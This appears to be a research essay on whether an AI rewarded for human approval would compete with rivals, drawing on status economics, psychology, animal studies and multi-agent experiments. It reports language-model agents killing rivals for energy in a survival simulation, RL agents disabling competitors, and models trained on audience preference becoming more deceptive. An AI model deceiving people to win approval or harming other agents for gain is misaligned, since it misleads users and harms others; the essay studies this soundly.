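An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* noticed a similar loss at work, though nobody had to sabotage a colleague to cause it. Colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, and each favour left a little debt and a little mutual awareness. Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration".

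Surveys suggest that the shortage extends beyond a few unusual companies. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports that 45% of 377 surveyed engineers and engineering leaders named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in that answer.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) provide better evidence in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They found that human bottlenecks absorbed much of the gain from AI coding tools. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI work has so far been a poor replacement for scarce human work. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, producers would raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%.

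They also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. This resembles the fixed total in the contest model, because more apps are dividing the same amount of use.

### How comparison makes approval scarce

A company that runs short of reviewers can hire more. Comparison creates a shortage that hiring can't fix.

Suppose ten assistants each submit a draft, and the editor marks every draft "good" or "not good". All ten could earn a "good". If she instead names the better draft in each of the 45 possible pairs, there are 45 wins to share, or 4.5 per assistant on average. That total stays the same even if all ten assistants become twice as good.

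The total number of wins is fixed, as the editor's hours were. So programmers who reward an agent only for the approval it receives, but measure that approval by counting its wins, have in effect written a relative reward.

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods of this kind positional, because what a person gets from them depends on where she stands relative to others. Economic growth can't give everyone a top job, though it can give everyone more bread. Hirsch compared competition for positional goods to a crowd standing on tiptoe, where nobody sees any better because everyone is doing it.

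Some good opinion is also positional. A listener can think that many pianists play beautifully, but she can think only one is the best in town. Byrnes usually treats being liked and being admired together. If an agent's reward function responded mainly to being liked, others could be liked too without reducing its reward. If it responded to being admired as the best, the agent would need its rivals to be worse than it is.

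Developers do use comparisons to train AI, though this creates less rivalry than it might seem. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements to build a model of human preferences, then use that model to train an AI. In the common pairwise version, people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *R*, so that

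probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*R*₁ − *R*₂))

If two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first, and a 2-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. The reward model learned to score answers from people's comparisons, but once developers have fitted it and stopped changing it, it can score a new answer without comparing it with any other. The reward is therefore not rival, because two AIs can both learn to write higher-scoring answers without taking points from each other.

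Group relative policy optimization, a method that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is also less competitive than it sounds. A model writes several answers to one question, and the method compares each answer's score with the group's average. But all the answers come from the same model, which learns from the whole group. The competition would be real if the answers came from separate agents and each agent learned only from its own answers.

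*When AI builds itself* contains an example of each kind of judgement, though Anthropic used both to evaluate models and not to train them. In one, a Claude model judged whether coding sessions had clearly succeeded without the user having to correct anything. Any number of sessions can pass that test, and 76% of those on the most open-ended tasks did in May 2026. (Grading against a fixed standard has problems of its own.)

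In the other, a Claude model compared a researcher's next step with one that an AI proposed, so one side could succeed only if the other failed. Anthropic's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic had picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, so the numbers don't show that the AI has better judgement in general.

Public leaderboards make companies compete for rank. On some, users vote between two anonymous answers, and the site ranks the models by these votes. Only one model can be first, even if all of them improve. A developer that rewarded a model for its place in the ranking would be using a relative reward, even if the developer called it something else.

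Comparison is harshest when developers keep only the model that people prefer. Suppose people prefer one model to another 51% of the time. If reward were proportional to votes, the two would receive almost the same amount, but if the developers retire the loser, the winner gets all the approval from then on. This is like raising effort to a very high power in Tullock's model, where even a tiny lead then wins the whole prize.

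A retired model also loses non-rival approval. Users could have thought well of both models for years, but a retired model no longer has users. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to care about its rival's score, even if its only goal is for people to like it.

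## Do people and animals compete for rank only when something is scarce?

Byrnes wants to copy a human drive, and people with that drive compete for rank. Whether a machine would do the same depends on why people compete.

Perhaps people want rank only because it gets them other things. An agent rewarded for absolute approval would then have the same reason to compete when approval was scarce, but not when there was enough for everyone. Perhaps people also have a separate drive for rank, which programmers could leave out as they would leave out spite. The worst case for the proposal is that when people want approval, they want more of it than others get. Programmers who copied that desire faithfully would create a relative reward, and plentiful approval wouldn't end the competition.

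### How people who don't want rank end up competing for it

Economists have built models in which everyone competes for status even though nobody wants it for itself. Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite (1992), in *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth*, start from the fact that markets don't allocate some things people care about, such as the most attractive spouse, a good seat at the dinner table or a respectful audience. They interpret status as the ranking that determines how well a person does in getting such things.

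Marriage is their main example. In a 1991 draft, Cole and colleagues work through a case with two generations. Every father starts with the same capital, consumes part of what it produces and leaves the rest to his son. Each woman in the son's generation has an endowment *j*, somewhere between 0 and 1, which adds to the happiness of the couple she belongs to. Couples share everything they consume, so women prefer richer men. The richest son marries the woman with the highest *j*, the next richest marries the next, and so on down the line. A father's utility is

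*u*(*c*₀) + *β*[*u*(*c*₁) + *j*]

where *c*₀ is his own consumption, *c*₁ is the consumption of his son's household, and *β* is the weight he gives to the next generation. Rank doesn't appear in the formula. But *j* depends on how the son's wealth compares with other sons' wealth, so a father who only wants his son's household to be happy has to care about rank.

The fathers start out alike and any of them could copy any other, so in equilibrium they all end up equally well off. The father whose son will marry the woman with *j* = 0 can ignore the competition, because saving less can't make the match any worse. For every other father, the utility lost by saving more exactly offsets the gain from a better match. If utility is logarithmic and fathers weigh the two generations equally (*β* = 1), the father at the bottom consumes half of his output, the father in the middle 19%, and the father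 at the top 10%.

The extra saving can't improve the matches overall, because the same women marry no matter how much the fathers save. If every father consumed half and they left the matches to chance, each could expect a match from the middle of the range without saving more. But then any father could get the best match by leaving his son slightly more than the others did. The assistants competing for the editor's time faced the same problem. The wives do gain from the extra saving, though, because they marry into richer households.

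The same people could also compete much less. Postlewaite (1997), in *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences*, describes a second arrangement that can last in some economies. Men inherit their rank, and the highest-ranked men marry the wealthiest women. If a couple breaks this rule, their sons drop to the lowest rank, so a woman who cares about her sons has a reason to turn down a richer man of lower rank. Saving no longer raises anyone's rank, so families save less, even though their preferences are the same.

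This is one of Postlewaite's main reasons for not assuming that people have a built-in preference for rank. If people care about rank because of how their society shares things out, their concern for rank should vary with how it does so, and researchers can check whether it does. He also distinguishes these cases from ordinary scarcity. When markets work perfectly, someone who wants a house on a desirable street needs to know only its price, however few such houses there are. How she compares with other people matters directly when what she wants has no price. If he is right, approval should make people care about rank, because an assistant can't buy the editor's respect.

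The models show that ordinary preferences are enough to produce competition for rank, but people may also care about rank for its own sake. Postlewaite finds the evolutionary case for an innate concern with rank compelling. In many species high-ranking animals get more food and more mates, so selection should have favoured animals that tried to rise. He doubts that evolution settled what counts as rank, since a hardwired wish for the most advanced university degree seems unlikely. He also suggests that parents who care only about how much their children will consume might teach them to care about rank, in case the children overlook its uses or prefer leisure. Children taught this way would care about rank as much as those born with the instinct.

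### Status as a by-product of approval

Byrnes thinks people want approval, but not rank, for its own sake. People with Approval Reward learn to seek prestige because being liked and admired reliably leads to pleasant encounters. He used to posit a separate innate drive to feel liked and admired, but now regards it as part of Approval Reward. He also doesn't think people are always seeking prestige. Someone who brings a friend good news enjoys the friend's pleasure, and any gain in standing is incidental. But he concedes that a theory in which prestige is always the goal would predict more or less the same behaviour, so watching what people do probably won't settle which is right.

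A forum post, *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, makes the bolder claim that evolution gave people status itself as a goal. Status can come from things as different as money, technical skill and military success, yet people recognise them and will plan for decades to get them. The author contrasts this with male sexual desire. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive, which suggests that evolution gave men a list of cues rather than the goal of having children. The author can't write a similar list for status, and notes that people pursue prestige even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces.

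One commenter replied that most people have a loose collection of status-related motives, and that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it. Byrnes thinks the drive has to start with in-person meetings and then generalises to similar situations, such as online exchanges. He also wondered whether the question is well defined, because we may be calling "status" whatever people turned out to want. The post's author later called it badly written and defended the narrower claim that evolution can turn at least one abstract concept into a long-term goal.

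We can't infer much about an absolute approval reward from either side's evidence. Decades-long career plans and forum reputations are evidence that people want high status, but not that they want other people's status to be lower.

### Being respected and being accepted

In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) make the fullest case that people want status for itself. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone. To count as fundamental, a motive must affect people's long-term well-being, drive many kinds of behaviour, exist in all sorts of people, and not be a by-product of some other motive. They conclude that the desire for status meets all four criteria.

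Some of their evidence is strong. In one set of studies, researchers measured people's standing in friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, and found that people one standard deviation higher in status were, on average, 0.45 standard deviations higher in well-being. The same researchers followed business students into their first jobs and found that the students' well-being rose or fell with their change in status.

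Anderson and colleagues tested only one rival explanation, that people seek status in order to belong. They didn't test whether people seek it for material benefits, though they list better access to scarce resources among the rewards of high status. So Cole and colleagues would also expect most of these findings. Material benefits don't as easily explain an experiment by Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, which Anderson and colleagues cite, because people in five countries gave up money for status in the form of applause.

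Belonging can be described as getting along with people and status as getting ahead of them, and people sometimes give up one for the other. In one study, people who promoted their own abilities seemed more competent but less likeable. People also avoid asking for help because it might lower their status, although asking for a favour can make others like them more. "Approval" includes both belonging and status, so programmers who wanted to avoid rivalry would have to reward only belonging.

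Psychologists have also studied whether self-esteem tracks acceptance or status. According to sociometer theory, it tracks how far other people accept us. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues, 2016) proposed hierometer theory, according to which self-esteem tracks status and adjusts how assertive people are, so that they do as well as they can in contests they might lose. Its two large surveys supported hierometer theory more consistently than sociometer theory. Surveys like these can't establish cause and effect, but *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2019) reported experiments that varied status and acceptance separately. An increase in either one raised people's self-esteem, while only higher status raised their narcissism. So people seem to keep track of both, and a machine that copied only the concern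 with acceptance might have less reason to compete.

Experiments reported by Anderson and colleagues suggest that people care about status even when they have plenty of it, so simply giving them more won't make them stop. In a negotiation experiment, participants who were told that everyone in their industry respected them became more concerned that the other negotiator should respect them too. In another experiment, people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. This doesn't prove that people want status for itself, because someone with high status has more to lose, and an agent rewarded for absolute approval can also fight harder to defend approval than to win it.

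### Do people want respect, or more respect than others get?

Anderson and Hildreth tried to answer this question directly in *Striving for superiority* (2016). In the first of its two studies, 226 students in groups of five rated one another's status from 1 to 7, using short personality profiles. The researchers then gave each student false feedback that their own rating was 4 or 6 and that the rest of the group averaged 4 or 6, varying the two numbers independently. Finally, they measured the students' mood, satisfaction with life and self-esteem.

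Students felt better when the others' ratings were lower. Even those who had received a 6 felt better if the others had received 4s than if everyone had a 6, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .051). Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth took this to show that people don't care at all about their absolute level of respect.

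A simpler explanation for the result is that the students wanted to lead. The researchers had told them that the ratings would decide who led the group in a later exercise. A student who only wanted to lead would be pleased to get a 6 among 4s. She would also be indifferent between getting a 6 among 6s and a 4 among 4s, because her chance of leading is the same in both groups. So the experiment can't distinguish people who want to be ahead for its own sake from people who want something that only the top-ranked person gets.

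The second study used a method from surveys about income. The best-known of these, *Is More Always Better?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 1998), asked people whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. According to Anderson and colleagues, people in that survey cared most about being ahead in things like attractiveness, intelligence and praise from a supervisor, and least about being ahead in vacation time. In a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, in 2005, people cared more about being ahead in income and the size of their home than in health and safety.

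A supervisor's praise is near the top of that list, which counts somewhat against the hope that a drive for approval would be harmless. But praise from a supervisor also helps decide who gets promoted, so people could want more of it than their colleagues get without caring about rank for its own sake. The choices were also hypothetical, and answers to a series of such questions can depend on which question comes first.

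Anderson and Hildreth avoided the last problem by asking each of 715 people online just one question about status. Everyone could choose a status of 5 in a group where the others averaged 6. The alternative was a group where the others averaged 4, but the person's own status there varied from one question to the next:

| Own status when the others average 4 | Share who preferred it to having 5 when the others average 6 |
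|---|---|
| 5.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 27% |

To summarise the answers, they estimated a number γ between 0 and 1 for how much people care about relative status. In effect, a person values each group at

own status / (others' average status)^γ

If γ is 0, only her own status counts, and if it is 1, only the ratio counts. Someone with a γ of 0.5 would be indifferent between the two groups if the alternative gave her a status of 4.08, because 5/√6 and 4.08/√4 are both about 2.04. The average estimate of γ was 0.52, and Anderson and Hildreth took this to mean that people gave relative and absolute status about equal importance.

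That average is less informative than it looks, because the same method would have given an average of 0.5 if everyone had tossed a coin. In the last row, a person with 3.33 among 4s has the same ratio as a person with 5 among 6s, so the 27% who chose 3.33 gave up a third of their status without improving their relative position by that measure. Some may have been comparing differences instead of ratios, and some may not have been paying much attention. The steady fall from 75% to 27% is better evidence. It suggests that many people will give up some respect to be ahead, and that fewer will do so when they have to give up more.

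Even that doesn't show that people want to be ahead for its own sake. The survey stated that a group tends to follow the suggestions of high-status members and ignore those of low-status members. A group can respect everyone but can't follow everyone's suggestions when they conflict, so respondents who wanted to get their way would have cared how their status compared with other people's. A better test would be whether people still want more respect than others have when it brings no influence, leadership or promotion.

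### Paying to make other people poorer

Experiments on burning money come closer to removing the instrumental motive. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, let participants spend their own money to destroy other participants' money. Nobody received the destroyed money, but most participants still destroyed some, and richer participants lost more.

When the spillover share was zero, participants got none of what a rival lost, so an agent that wanted only money would have kept its own. People in the fixed-wage experiment by Charness and colleagues made a similar choice to give up money, so the result probably isn't specific to one laboratory. At least some human rivalry doesn't depend on getting a share of what the rival loses.

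But a taste for rank is only one possible motive. Participants may have taken money from the richest to make everyone more equal, because they resented wealth they didn't think others had earned, or simply because the experimenter had given them the option. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), Abbink and Herrmann found that people destroyed less of a partner's money when the partner could tell whether a person or chance had destroyed it. If they held back because they didn't want to look nasty, then wanting approval discourages some attacks on rivals as well as encouraging others.

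Byrnes would attribute paying to hurt someone for no gain to spite, which he means to leave out of an AGI. If he can leave it out, these experiments overstate how hard an AGI with Approval Reward would compete. They don't support the stronger claim that such an AGI wouldn't compete at all, because nobody in them could gain by taking money from others.

### Chicks that fight over food and chicks that fight anyway

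Researchers can change how scarce food is for nestling birds. Blue-footed booby and egret chicks attack their nestmates, sometimes fatally. Drummond and García Chavelas (1989), in *Food Shortage Influences Sibling Aggression in the Blue-Footed Booby*, taped booby chicks' necks so that they couldn't swallow much food. The older chicks became more aggressive towards the younger ones. We'd expect this if the chicks fight to get food, although hunger might also just make them irritable.

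By contrast, Mock, Lamey and Ploger (1987), in *Proximate and Ultimate Roles of Food Amount in Regulating Egret Sibling Aggression*, found that egret chicks' aggression did not depend on how much food they had.

Scarcity could still explain why egrets fight. If food often runs short later, a chick that has already dominated its siblings will eat first during the shortage, so selection could favour chicks that fight before they are hungry. An animal may therefore compete for rank even when food is plentiful because its ancestors often faced shortages. The human desire for status could have the same history, which would reconcile Postlewaite's models with the evidence that people keep wanting status after they get it.

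The comparison with people is limited because egret chicks that peck each other into submission are competing for dominance, not admiration. *Dominance in Humans* (Zeng, Cheng and Henrich) treats dominance as separate from prestige. But the egrets show that an agent's behaviour when resources are plentiful depends on what shaped its drives as well as on what it currently lacks. Programming an absolute approval reward wouldn't give an AGI the egret's readiness to fight, though selection among competing agents might.

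## Have trained agents learned to beat rivals without being rewarded for it?

Researchers who train artificial agents choose what to reward, so they can reward an agent only for what it collects, give it a way to hinder a rival, and see whether it learns to hinder the rival anyway. Experiments on people can't fully explain why they compete for rank, because nobody chose what people find rewarding.

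### Two agents, some apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained at the AI company DeepMind to play a simple game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples. They receive a reward of 1 for each apple, which grows back in the same place after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time.

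Neither agent gains or loses any reward when one fires at the other, so the only reason to fire is to compete for the apples. The agents' reward is absolute, but it comes from apples instead of approval.

Each agent was a small neural network that learned to estimate the future reward from each of eight actions. It acted at random at first, then gradually shifted to choosing the action with the highest estimate. The two agents learned separately, and each treated the other as part of its environment, without modeling what the other was learning.

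Leibo and colleagues varied how long the apples took to grow back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often the agents fired while both were in play. Agents fired a lot when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful or the removal was short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further training, it almost always rose.

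The arithmetic of spoiling given earlier explains both effects. Firing takes a little time that an agent could have spent collecting apples. If apples grow slowly, one agent can collect nearly all of them, so most of what the absent rival would have eaten goes to the agent that fired. The spillover share is then close to 1, and a longer absence gives that agent more apples. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the spillover share is close to zero. Leibo and colleagues found that no agents learned to attack in that condition, even those that gave future rewards the most weight.

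An agent may learn to attack partly because its rival has, and not only out of greed. Leibo and colleagues also paired agents that had learned to be peaceful or aggressive in different combinations and recorded how many apples each collected. When the agents faced a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which both do better if neither fires than if both do, but each does better by firing whatever the other does. A peaceful agent that meets an aggressive one spends much of the game removed from it. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, which at least gives each some time alone with the apples.

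The same could happen with approval. An assistant that expects a colleague to report its mistakes to the editor has a reason to report the colleague's mistakes first, even if it would have been content with half of the editor's time.

### Patience and skill made the agents more aggressive

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more readily. Hitting a rival brings more apples only later, when the agent has them to itself. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an apple now, while with a factor of 0.9 it is worth almost nothing.

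In repeated contests, patience helped agents hold back, but only because they could remember and punish cheating. The Gathering agents chose each action from what they could see at that moment, so they couldn't remember past attacks or threaten to punish them, as the grim trigger strategy does. Patience may therefore encourage attacks unless agents keep track of one another, in which case it may encourage restraint.

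Larger networks also attacked more. Collecting apples is easy to learn because it hardly depends on what the other agent does, whereas hitting a moving rival takes careful aim. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf nearby is rewarded, and each receives more if both are there. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks cooperated more in this game, because hunting as a pair is the harder skill.

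More capable agents were thus better at whichever difficult behaviour the game rewarded. If that holds for other learners, a weak agent that leaves its rivals alone isn't good evidence that a stronger one would. Unlike agents with more capacity, agents that learned from a larger store of past play attacked less, probably because experience improved their dodging more than their aiming.

The agents in Gathering were tiny networks, and the game let them remove a rival with a single action. We can't infer from Gathering how much an advanced AI would compete, but it does show that agents given an absolute reward can still learn to attack rivals, even when they are too simple to plan an attack.

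### Hundreds of agents and too little food

A result from the following year seems to repeat this on a much larger scale. Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, put agents in a game called Survival, or Survivor, with 160 pieces of food worth 5 each. When there were about 230 agents (the paper gives both 225 and 230), they gathered food and left each other alone, and 227 were still alive at the end. When there were 630, those near the food rushed to eat it while those further away began killing other agents, and only 490 survived.

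Food was scarce, with about 0.7 of a piece per agent in the smaller population and 0.25 in the larger one. But scarcity may not be why the agents learned to kill, because the game partly rewarded killing. An agent lost 0.1 for attacking alone but earned 1 for attacking as part of a group. The agents that couldn't see any food formed groups, so they may have been attacking for the bonus rather than to get rid of competitors.

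The training method also makes the result hard to interpret. In Gathering, each agent learned from its own reward, but Khan and colleagues trained one policy for all the agents to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. If three agents attack and kill a fourth, the attackers earn 3 between them and the victim loses 1. The total rises by 2 even if nobody eats anything extra, so the attack counts as teamwork under this training.

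The smaller population's average reward of 946 is also odd, because all the food together was worth only 800. Either those agents were also earning the group bonus without killing many of their victims, or the published rules leave out part of the scoring. Crowding clearly changed what the agents did, but finding out why would require rerunning the game without the bonus and with a separate reward for each agent.

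### Pecking orders without a reward for rank

The agents in Gathering fought, but the experiment didn't examine whether they formed lasting ranks. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) found that ranks can form among learners that aren't rewarded for rank.

Rachum and colleagues had a population of six agents play the game of Chicken, pairing them at random in every round. Each agent in a pair chose "hawk" or "dove". If one played hawk and the other dove, the hawk got 5 and the dove got −2. Two doves got 0 each, and two hawks got −10 each. An agent could observe only which opponent it was facing. Each agent had its own network and learned from its own score with a standard algorithm.

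Rachum and colleagues trained 300 such populations. In nearly every pair, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove. Which agent ended up on top was arbitrary, and the populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Of these, 231 formed a straight line from top to bottom, with no cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, only about 2% of six-agent groups would have formed a linear hierarchy. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes, and only 720 of them are linear. So what an agent learned against one opponent must have affected how it played against others, much as an animal that wins one fight becomes more likely to win the next.

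The agents didn't need to want rank to end up competing for it, because rank paid:

| Number of opponents an agent dominates | Its average score per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

The agent at the bottom can't improve its position on its own. If it plays hawk against an opponent that always plays hawk, it gets −10 instead of −2. So every agent that dominates another punishes challenges from below, even though it is only playing the move that has earned it the most.

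Almost every agent still does better in the hierarchy than it would without one. If the agents couldn't tell each other apart and all behaved the same way, at equilibrium each would play hawk about 38% of the time and average −0.77. In the hierarchy the average is 1.5, and only the lowest-ranked agent does worse than −0.77. When Rachum and colleagues scrambled the information about opponents' identities, the agents formed weaker dominance relationships or none. If an audience kept rival AIs anonymous from one another, ranks might be less likely to form, but on these numbers the AIs could also fight more.

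The ranks could persist after agents were replaced. Rachum and colleagues moved two experienced agents into a group with four untrained ones and let the newcomers learn. In the median case, 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those in the original population, compared with an expected 50% if they had formed at random. If a developer replaced the most aggressive AI in a group, the replacement might learn to behave the same way.

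In Chicken, an agent gets the top payoff of 5 only when its opponent yields, so both agents can't get it at once. Rachum and colleagues didn't vary scarcity, so their experiment can't show that the ranks would disappear if there were enough for everyone. The ranks also depend on the threat of a fight that hurts both sides, so they reflect dominance rather than prestige. Agents competing for an editor's approval would need a similar threat to form ranks of this kind. For example, if each could destroy the other's reputation at some cost to its own, the one that had learned to back down might keep backing down.

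A hierarchy doesn't have to involve rivalry. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calls an agent a leader when the other agents' actions depend more on its situation than its actions depend on theirs. Agents that share an objective can have leaders in this sense without any agent losing reward by following.

### Foragers that hurried and then slowed down

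More rivals don't always mean more competition in the long run. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) simulated thousands of agents foraging on a large grid. The agents had no reward function. Each reproduced if it kept its energy high enough for long enough, and died if its energy ran out. Its offspring inherited a slightly altered copy of its neural network. Food spread from existing food, so an agent that ate everything nearby would have less to eat later.

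Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 of the evolved agents individually. Nine of them ate less greedily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce, which let the food spread. In another test, the researchers let the agents reproduce, and newcomers soon began eating too. Consumption per agent rose significantly. After this initial rush, the group slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed close to food without eating it.

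We'd expect the first response from agents sharing a limited supply, because food that one agent leaves may go to another. The second is more encouraging, since the agents became restrained again while their competitors were still there. But the newcomers were the agents' own offspring. Hamon and colleagues suggest that evolution may have favoured parents who left food for their young, and an AI's unrelated rivals would have no similar protection.

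This result is also about selection, and it is fragile. The population eventually collapsed in three of the researchers' five simulations, and their main analysis follows only one of the other two. The agents also couldn't attack one another, so the experiment concerns how fast they ate and provides no evidence about spoiling.

### Language models that ran out of energy

Before they play these games, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave when resources are short. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models in a simulated world where agents spend energy to act and die when it runs out. The prompt described the rules but gave the models no goal. Agents could share energy with others, or kill another agent and take its energy.

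In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Staying put used 1 unit per step. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, and in many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died.

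Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as evidence of a survival instinct that models absorb from human writing, but the evidence is weak. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, and the spread of the sharing figures also fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five trials out of six. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%, or one in six. A gap that large between two sets of six trials would appear by chance about 8% of the time. If the effect is real, that sentence removed most of the aggression, which suggests that GPT-4o was responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in.

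The researchers also say that larger models were more aggressive. But GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked, so size alone doesn't explain which models did. None of the eight models is current, and they differ too widely to support a guess about how a newer one would behave.

The attacks fit spillover, because the killer took the victim's energy and this rule was in the prompt. But there was no matching test in which the attacker gained nothing. In a longer simulation with food that grew back, GPT-4o shared often but still attacked occasionally, so extreme scarcity wasn't necessary. The experiment involved no training, so it shows what behaviour these models had already learned but not whether a reward would teach it to them. That makes it weaker evidence about brain-like AGI than Gathering, even though its agents were much more capable.

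Some language-model agents have tended towards cooperation instead, though they weren't good at working together, according to preliminary results in *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024). The agents, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, played a game called Commons Harvest, in which they collected apples and could immobilise other players. Apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy players can destroy the supply for everyone.

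The number of attacks would be a misleading measure of rivalry in this game. Three language-model agents shared the orchard with two bots that overharvested and attacked anyone close to them. Mosquera and colleagues point out that the group would do best if its members stopped the bots. An attack could therefore help everyone else, as exposing a rival's lies to the editor would.

### Training a model on an audience's approval

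In all these experiments, the agents competed for apples, food, energy or points. El and Zou (2025) studied something closer to approval in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models on an audience's reactions.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: writing sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personal histories. Each simulated person read both messages, wrote down some thoughts and chose the message they preferred.

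El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In the simpler one, they kept the message that most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the other, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of both messages. They then set each trained model against its untrained version and had GPT-4o check both models' messages for deception and other harmful content.

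These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of the audience's choices rose above 50%:

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Messages flagged as deceptive before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
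| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, deception rose in five of the six cases and fell in only one. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model reported "at least 78" deaths as 80. Both models also used populist language more often in their campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in their posts.

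The paper's abstract gives more dramatic figures. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% sales increase raised Llama's deception by 5.7%, and the method that produced the 14% rise in deception raised sales by 5.9 points. The election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation. The social media figures come from the same model and training method. They include a 188.6% rise in disinformation, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

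Large percentage increases can also involve very few messages. El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, so Qwen's 40% increase in deceptive pitches under text feedback is a rise from about 9 pitches to 13. The increase in its false posts, from about 17 to 49, is harder to dismiss.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections still increased, by 18% and 19% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The researchers checked one case with human readers, who also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's, 56% of the time.

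So training on approval can make a model more deceptive, at least with some audiences. We can't tell from this study whether competition causes this, because a message succeeded only by beating another message. El and Zou never trained a model on how much the audience liked one message by itself. (An earlier section covers how pairwise judging affects an otherwise absolute reward.)

The competition was also milder than the paper's market framing suggests. Both messages in each training comparison came from the same model, so no separate agent lost anything when one message won. A model could not interfere with another model's message or take away its audience. It could do better only by writing something more appealing, and false claims harmed the readers who believed them.

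An absolute reward might well have taught the same deception. If readers give a silicone watch case 8 out of 10 and an ordinary one 6, a model rewarded for high ratings can gain by falsely calling the case silicone, even if it is the only seller. A rival could make this worse by forcing an honest seller to choose between lying and losing customers. Measuring that extra pressure would require training one group of models on separate ratings and another on comparisons, with the same products and audience. The readers should also be able to check the facts. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a false claim, which simulated readers who saw only the two messages could hardly do.

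### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Gathering comes closest to testing the argument about scarcity, but making the apples grow back faster both ends the shortage and removes what an agent gains by removing a rival. To find out whether agents attack only for gain, an experiment needs a condition in which approval is still scarce but hindering a rival brings the attacker none of it.

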